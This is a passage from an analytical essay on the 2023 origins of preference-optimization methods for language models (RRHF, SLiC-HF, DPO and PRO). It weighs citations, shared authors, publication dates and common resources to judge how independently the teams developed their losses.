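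Preferences remain useful where no program can check the answer, and DPO is still a standard method for such tasks. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) lists it as a part of alignment training, alongside RLHF, fine-tuning on selected samples and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) recommends DPO and similar methods when resources are limited. But researchers have also tried to extend verifiable rewards to open-ended writing. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) proposes one such method and uses DPO as a baseline.

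### Why DPO and not the others

Measured quality seems to be only part of the explanation for DPO's lead, since much of the evidence came too late to have started it. The tests by Xu and colleagues and by Meng and colleagues date from April and May 2024, and both papers already described DPO as popular or widely adopted. Only the comparison with SLiC-HF was available in 2023. Developers also continued to use DPO after SimPO beat it in all four of Meng and colleagues' setups.

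DPO's theory had two practical benefits. It supplied the reference model, which accounted for most of DPO's advantage over SLiC-HF on human comparisons. It also gave other researchers more obvious parts to modify than a ranking loss borrowed from summarization did. Liu and colleagues' survey of DPO sorts the later literature into four branches, each corresponding to a component of the DPO loss.

Early open models probably mattered more for adoption. Zephyr and Tulu 2 both appeared in late 2023 with downloadable DPO versions and recipes that others could copy. Meng and colleagues followed Zephyr's training pipeline for their base setups. Zhao and colleagues did the same in their 2024 work on ordinal preferences, taking their settings from Hugging Face's *Alignment Handbook*, a public collection of training recipes. DPO thus had both a simple loss and models that other teams wanted to reproduce.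 Simple code and an early release weren't enough for RRHF, which took only about 30 lines on top of SFT and had produced an open model, Wombat, in April 2023, before DPO existed. Wombat was for research use only, and its training data depended on ChatGPT's answers and ratings.

Naming and classification made DPO's lead look larger than it was. The survey, a work about DPO, covers RRHF, SLiC-HF and PRO in a few paragraphs under "other preference optimization". Hugging Face's TRL training library offers a hinge loss as a setting of its DPO trainer. Zhao and colleagues' "SLiC" baseline uses DPO's implicit reward, and Haldar and colleagues use the name PL-DPO for a ranking loss they credit to the PRO team. By 2026, a method could count as a DPO variant even if it combined a hinge loss, a length-normalized score, an SFT term and a full ranking, all of which the other three papers had used in 2023.

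## How independent were the four groups?

Scientists often make the same discovery at about the same time. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that this is the normal pattern. Once a field has the necessary tools and enough people are working on a problem, several of them are likely to solve it. Merton thought that many discoveries credited to one person would also have been made by others if they hadn't dropped the problem when the first result came out. If he was right, it isn't surprising that four alternatives to PPO appeared within 80 days.

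Two teams can be independent in several senses, though. They may not have known of each other's work, may not have drawn on the same earlier work, or may have had no members in common, and one of these can be true without the others. For example, the RRHF and SLiC-HF teams show no sign of having known of each other's work, but both of their losses draw on the summarization research of 2022.

### Who cited whom

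First versions of papers are the best guide to what a team had read, because authors often add references later. The first version of RRHF doesn't mention RAFT, which came out two days after it. In a revised version, Yuan and colleagues call RAFT the work most similar to their own.

Yuan and colleagues credit BRIO in the sentence that introduces their ranking loss. They don't cite SLiC in either version of their paper, although SLiC had been public for more than six months when RRHF appeared and also used a hinge loss on pairs of texts.

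SLiC-HF cites BRIO and SLiC, introducing them together as methods that align a model's likelihoods with some measure of quality and so offer an alternative to reinforcement learning. It doesn't cite RRHF, which had been public for 36 days when SLiC-HF appeared.

The first version of DPO has 45 references but doesn't cite BRIO, SLiC, RRHF or SLiC-HF. For the formula that gives the best policy for a reward, Rafailov and colleagues cite two papers on weighted regression, a method from robotics and control. They also cite a 2018 tutorial on control as probabilistic inference. They knew some summarization research, but the papers they cite on it used reinforcement learning.

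PRO cites RRHF and DPO repeatedly but not BRIO, SLiC or SLiC-HF. Its wording also shows that Song and colleagues had read DPO closely. DPO refers to building AI systems that are "safe, performant, and controllable", and PRO, in a sentence that cites DPO, refers to systems that are "secure, efficient, and manageable". PRO's summary of RLHF goes through the same steps as DPO's, often in similar phrases.

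This shows that Song's team had the DPO paper while writing, but not that they designed PRO after reading it. The June preprint reports no DPO runs, but it uses RRHF as a baseline and compares PRO with it in a separate human evaluation. People preferred PRO's reply in 40% of comparisons and RRHF's in 22.5%. Those figures are consistent with 32 wins and 18 losses in 80 comparisons. If people had no preference between the two methods, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6.5% of the time. The choice of baselines suggests that the team planned the project around RRHF and that DPO appeared after the experiments had begun.

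Song and colleagues also seem to have missed part of the DPO paper. The appendix to DPO's first version already contained the Plackett-Luce loss, which differs from PRO's loss only in how it scores a response. The June version of PRO doesn't mention Plackett-Luce, but connects PRO with contrastive learning and cites a 2016 loss from image recognition that compares one positive example with many negative ones at once. PRO makes that kind of comparison at each place in the ranking, so the team may have derived its loss without seeing DPO's appendix.

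Only seven references appear in all four papers. Three are the papers that introduced GPT-3, Google's language model PaLM, and PPO. The other four are RLHF studies by Ziegler et al., Stiennon et al., Ouyang et al., and Anthropic, whose paper released the Helpful and Harmless data. Each of these studies fits a reward model to human comparisons, so all four teams knew of a loss that ranks responses. They still had to think of applying such a loss to the language model's own probabilities, as BRIO and SLiC had done with rankings based on similarity to a reference.

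### What a missing citation is worth

A missing citation doesn't prove that a team was unaware of a paper, and there are clear counterexamples among these four. One of DPO's baselines is called "Unlikelihood", after the method that Welleck and colleagues published in 2019. The first version of DPO doesn't cite their paper, but it's hard to believe that Rafailov and colleagues came up with the name themselves.

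PRO's omission of BRIO is a similar case. Song and colleagues ran RRHF with its official code and described its loss in their paper. One of them had helped write RRHF, so at least that author must have known that its loss came from BRIO. The team may have thought that citing RRHF, the more recent paper, was enough.

The newest works SLiC-HF cites first appeared in December 2022. It cites neither LLaMA nor GPT-4, which people at Google had certainly heard of by May, so the lack of a citation to RRHF is almost no evidence about whether Zhao and colleagues had seen it.

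Authors may also leave out a paper because they consider it irrelevant, run short of space, or follow the custom that nobody has to discuss work published while they were finishing their own. Lack of time can't explain why PRO omits SLiC-HF, since SLiC-HF came out in mid-May and PRO cites preprints from June. But Song and colleagues trained chat models on dialogue, whereas Zhao and colleagues summarized Reddit posts with T5, so Song's group could easily have missed SLiC-HF or decided that it didn't matter.

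A citation doesn't prove influence, because authors can learn of a paper after having their own idea and cite it before they finish writing. Hejna and Sadigh's later appendix on DPO, for instance, doesn't mean that DPO influenced IPL.

The most informative references are those in which a team says its method drew on earlier work. Yuan and colleagues wrote that BRIO inspired their loss, and Zhao and colleagues presented SLiC-HF as an application of SLiC. Such statements make a method look less original, so the teams had little reason to make them unless they were true. DPO's reference list is weaker evidence, because a team can leave out work that influenced it.

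### Shared authors

SLiC and SLiC-HF share five authors: Yao Zhao, Rishabh Joshi, Misha Khalman, Mohammad Saleh and Peter J. Liu. Each paper has one other author, Shashi Narayan for SLiC and Tianqi Liu for SLiC-HF. SLiC-HF is therefore best seen as the next stage of a project that began in 2022.

Fei Huang of Alibaba is the last author of RRHF and the fifth of seven authors of PRO. The last author is often the senior member of a team, who may supervise many projects, so his name on both papers doesn't prove that he brought the idea from one to the other. PRO's corresponding authors were Bowen Yu of Alibaba and Houfeng Wang of Peking University, neither of whom worked on RRHF. But Song and colleagues released PRO's code in a conversational AI repository from DAMO Academy, the Alibaba laboratory behind RRHF, so the PRO team would probably have heard about RRHF early even without Huang.

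None of DPO's six authors, all at Stanford, worked on any of the other three papers. The acknowledgments show no links either. DPO's name only organizations that provided money or computing, and RRHF's name one person, Tianhang Zhu, who isn't an author of any of the four papers.

Author lists don't show every contact between research teams. Researchers hear about unfinished work from former colleagues, at talks and on social media, and reviewers read papers before publication. The DPO team has no recorded connection to the other teams, but it may still have had contact with them.

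### How the DPO team described its starting point

DPO is the only one of the four papers to say which author contributed which idea. According to its statement, the work began with Archit Sharma's interest in weighted regression and with autoregressive reward models, which Rafailov proposed in discussions with Eric Mitchell. Mitchell wrote the first implementation and ran the first experiments. Sharma also wrote an early analysis that connected DPO with weighted regression and unlikelihood. Chelsea Finn, Christopher Manning and Stefano Ermon supervised the work and suggested ideas.

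These ingredients fit the loss that came out of them. Weighted regression starts from the same formula as DPO, in which the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. It then trains the model to imitate sampled responses, with more weight on those that have higher rewards:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

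In the basil example, the rewards were 0, 1 and 2 and $\beta$ was 1, so the weights are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. One sample of response C therefore counts as much as about seven samples of response A. This is weighted SFT, so it doesn't need PPO or a value model, but it still needs a reward model to supply $r$.

An autoregressive reward model works through a response one token at a time and adds up a score for each token. A language model's log-probabilities add up in the same way, and so does DPO's implicit reward:

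$$\hat{r}_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Someone thinking about both ideas had a formula connecting rewards with policies and a reason to want a reward model that resembled a language model. Solving the formula for the reward, instead of using it to weight samples, gives DPO. The statement doesn't describe this step, so this is only a plausible reconstruction. The connection with unlikelihood training is easier to see, because DPO's gradient raises one response's log-likelihood and lowers another's, weighting each pair.

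DPO also lacks the features that would suggest borrowing from BRIO or SLiC. It has no margin, no division by length and no cross-entropy term. Like them, it compares two responses, but the standard reward-model loss in RLHF already did that.

A contribution statement is limited evidence, because authors write it after the work is finished to divide credit among themselves. This one gives no dates, and the team had no need to mention outside influences in it. But it was part of the paper's first version, before anyone knew how popular DPO would become, so the team had less reason to improve the story than they would have had a year later.

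DPO and RRHF both describe a language model as a reward model, which may make the two papers look less independent. DPO's subtitle says that a language model is secretly a reward model. In April, Yuan and colleagues had ended the first version of their RRHF paper by saying that a model trained with RRHF could be viewed as both a language model and a reward model. They also wrote that, with human labels, "we are exactly training a reward model from human preferences".

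The two claims differ in substance, however. RRHF uses the average log-probability of a response as a score because it works reasonably well. Rafailov and colleagues proved that the log-ratio between two models can represent any class of rewards. The general idea is also older than either paper, since BRIO had already used one model to write summaries and rank them. Anyone who trains a language model's probabilities to predict preferences is likely to notice that the model can then judge responses, so the similarity is weak evidence that one paper influenced the other.

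### What the calendar allows

RRHF appeared on 11 April, SLiC-HF on 17 May, DPO on 29 May and PRO on 30 June. Rafailov and colleagues published DPO at NeurIPS 2023, which had a submission deadline of 17 May, so they must have had a complete paper by the day SLiC-HF came out. They may have revised the text before posting it, but they can't have built their submission on the SLiC-HF preprint. They could have read the earlier SLiC paper, which had been available since September 2022.

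RRHF, however, could have influenced DPO, because it appeared 36 days before the deadline. Yuan and colleagues must have run RRHF's own experiments with Alpaca in less time than that, since Stanford released Alpaca on 13 March and they posted their paper 29 days later. They may have had the idea earlier.

Besides devising a new loss, Rafailov and colleagues had to write the proofs, train 22 models on film reviews, and run further experiments on summaries and dialogue. Most of this work probably began before RRHF appeared on 11 April. The latest dated preprint in their reference list is from the first days of April, about a week before RRHF, which suggests that they had already surveyed the literature by then, though they may have kept reading new papers after they stopped adding references.

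PRO appeared 32 days after DPO. If 29 days were enough for the RRHF experiments, Song and colleagues had time to read DPO, change their plans and write a paper. They may instead have nearly finished the project when DPO appeared, so the timing doesn't show whether DPO influenced PRO.

The deadline also makes the dates look more remarkable than they are. Teams often post a preprint soon after submitting it to a conference, so papers that took different amounts of time to write come out together. IPL, which was also submitted to NeurIPS, appeared five days before DPO. The gap between two such preprints depends partly on when each team chose to post, so it is weak evidence of when either had its idea.

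Published papers can't show who had an idea first, because one laboratory may delay a preprint for internal review or more experiments while another posts early results within weeks. Dated drafts, notebooks or messages could show who did. Public code histories are less useful, since they often begin when a team releases its code. Conference reviews are written after submission, and interviews about DPO would rely on what people remember now that it is famous.

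### Each pair compared

The table collects the evidence for each pair of papers. "Shared source" means earlier work that both losses can be traced to, beyond the general RLHF literature.

| Pair, in order of appearance | Days apart | Does the later paper cite the earlier one? | Shared source | Shared authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF and SLiC-HF | 36 | No | BRIO, directly for RRHF and partly through SLiC for SLiC-HF | None |
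| RRHF and DPO | 48 | No | None known | None |
| RRHF and PRO | 80 | Yes, and uses it as a baseline | BRIO, through RRHF | Fei Huang |
| SLiC-HF and DPO | 12 | No | None known | None |
| SLiC-HF and PRO | 44 | No | BRIO, indirectly for both | None |
| DPO and PRO | 32 | Yes | None known | None |

SLiC-HF and DPO have the strongest case for full independence, because the evidence in every column supports it and the deadline rules out the most obvious form of influence. RRHF and DPO have the next strongest. Their sources and authors differ, but the DPO team had time to read RRHF.

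RRHF and SLiC-HF were probably developed independently of each other, but both can be traced to BRIO. The connection is closer for RRHF, since Yuan and colleagues named BRIO as their inspiration and started from its formula. SLiC-HF is connected through the SLiC paper, which also drew on BRIO. But Zhao and colleagues carried over the simpler loss for pairs, and machine translation researchers had used similar losses years earlier, so the Google team might have found its loss without BRIO.

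PRO and RRHF are not independent in any of the three senses. PRO and DPO are harder to judge, because Song and colleagues knew of DPO before they published but could have taken the Bradley-Terry model at the center of both methods from standard RLHF. The PRO and SLiC-HF teams probably had no contact, and the only known link between their methods is through RRHF and BRIO.

### Convergence, lineage or common pressure

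Someone arguing that the groups converged independently could cite SLiC-HF and DPO. Two teams with no recorded connection arrived at losses that take a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response and change the log-probabilities of those two responses. Both trained on the Reddit comparisons that OpenAI had released. SLiC-HF extended a summarization loss, while DPO solved an equation from control theory, so neither needed the other's derivation. IPL and RAFT show that other researchers were also looking for alternatives to PPO at the time, as Merton would have predicted.

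This is convincing for DPO and the summarization methods, but the four papers were not four separate discoveries. Zhao and colleagues were continuing their own project, and Song and colleagues had read two of the other papers. The number of discoveries also depends on what counts as the discovery. If it is training a language model on a ranking of its own log-probabilities, BRIO and SLiC had already done that in 2022. If it is doing this with human preferences, RRHF and SLiC-HF did so separately, from closely related starting points. If it is deriving such a loss from the RLHF objective, DPO is the only one of the four that did so.

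What the teams wrote and the features that passed from one method to the next suggest that RRHF, SLiC-HF and PRO share a summarization lineage and that DPO is separate. RRHF kept most of BRIO's loss, SLiC-HF kept SLiC's, and PRO scores responses the same way as RRHF and has the same kind of SFT term. The RRHF and PRO teams both trained LLaMA on the Helpful and Harmless data, added responses to the dataset's own pairs and ranked them with a reward model. Only DPO has a reference model in its loss, which comes from RLHF's KL penalty.

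PRO belongs only partly to this lineage and is better described as a combination of the RRHF and DPO lines. Its score and training setup came from the RRHF side, but its logistic loss came from the Bradley-Terry model. Song and colleagues asked whether a language model could learn the Bradley-Terry comparison directly, without PPO. Rafailov and colleagues had answered that question a month earlier, and Song's team had read their answer.

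The common-pressure explanation begins with the fact that all four teams complained that PPO was computationally demanding or difficult. Several used the same public resources, including the trlX library, to look for something simpler. The table shows what each team used in its experiments.

| | RRHF | SLiC-HF | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogue preferences | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
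| OpenAI's Reddit preferences | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| LLaMA | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| trlX | Settings for PPO | No | PPO, and an SFT model trained with it | SFT and RLHF baselines |

Every team relied on other people's code, settings or outputs for at least part of its comparison with PPO. Three teams used trlX, and Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's existing summaries. This supports the view that PPO was hard to set up, though the teams had an interest in saying so.

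Shared resources can also explain similarities that might look like copying. The RRHF and DPO papers both include a film-review experiment with GPT-2 and a sentiment classifier. The RRHF paper took its setup from a 2022 benchmark by Rajkumar Ramamurthy and colleagues, which the DPO paper also cites, so each team could have chosen the experiment without seeing the other's work.

Common pressure explains the timing of RRHF and PRO best. Both depended on LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023, and on answers from ChatGPT, which was only a few months old. Academic groups and companies without a large model of their own could now run this kind of experiment, but PPO was the part they had the fewest resources for.

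It explains SLiC-HF less well. Zhao and colleagues used a T5 model and Reddit comparisons, both public since 2020, and a loss their own group had published in September 2022, so they could have run their experiments without anything released in 2023. ChatGPT's success may have made human feedback more urgent at Google, but the paper gives no reason for its timing.

Pressure to avoid PPO also does not determine what replaces it. The same complaints led the RAFT team to imitate the best samples without a ranking loss, Yuan and colleagues to adapt a hinge loss, and Rafailov and colleagues to derive a logistic one. To explain those choices, we have to look at what each team already knew.
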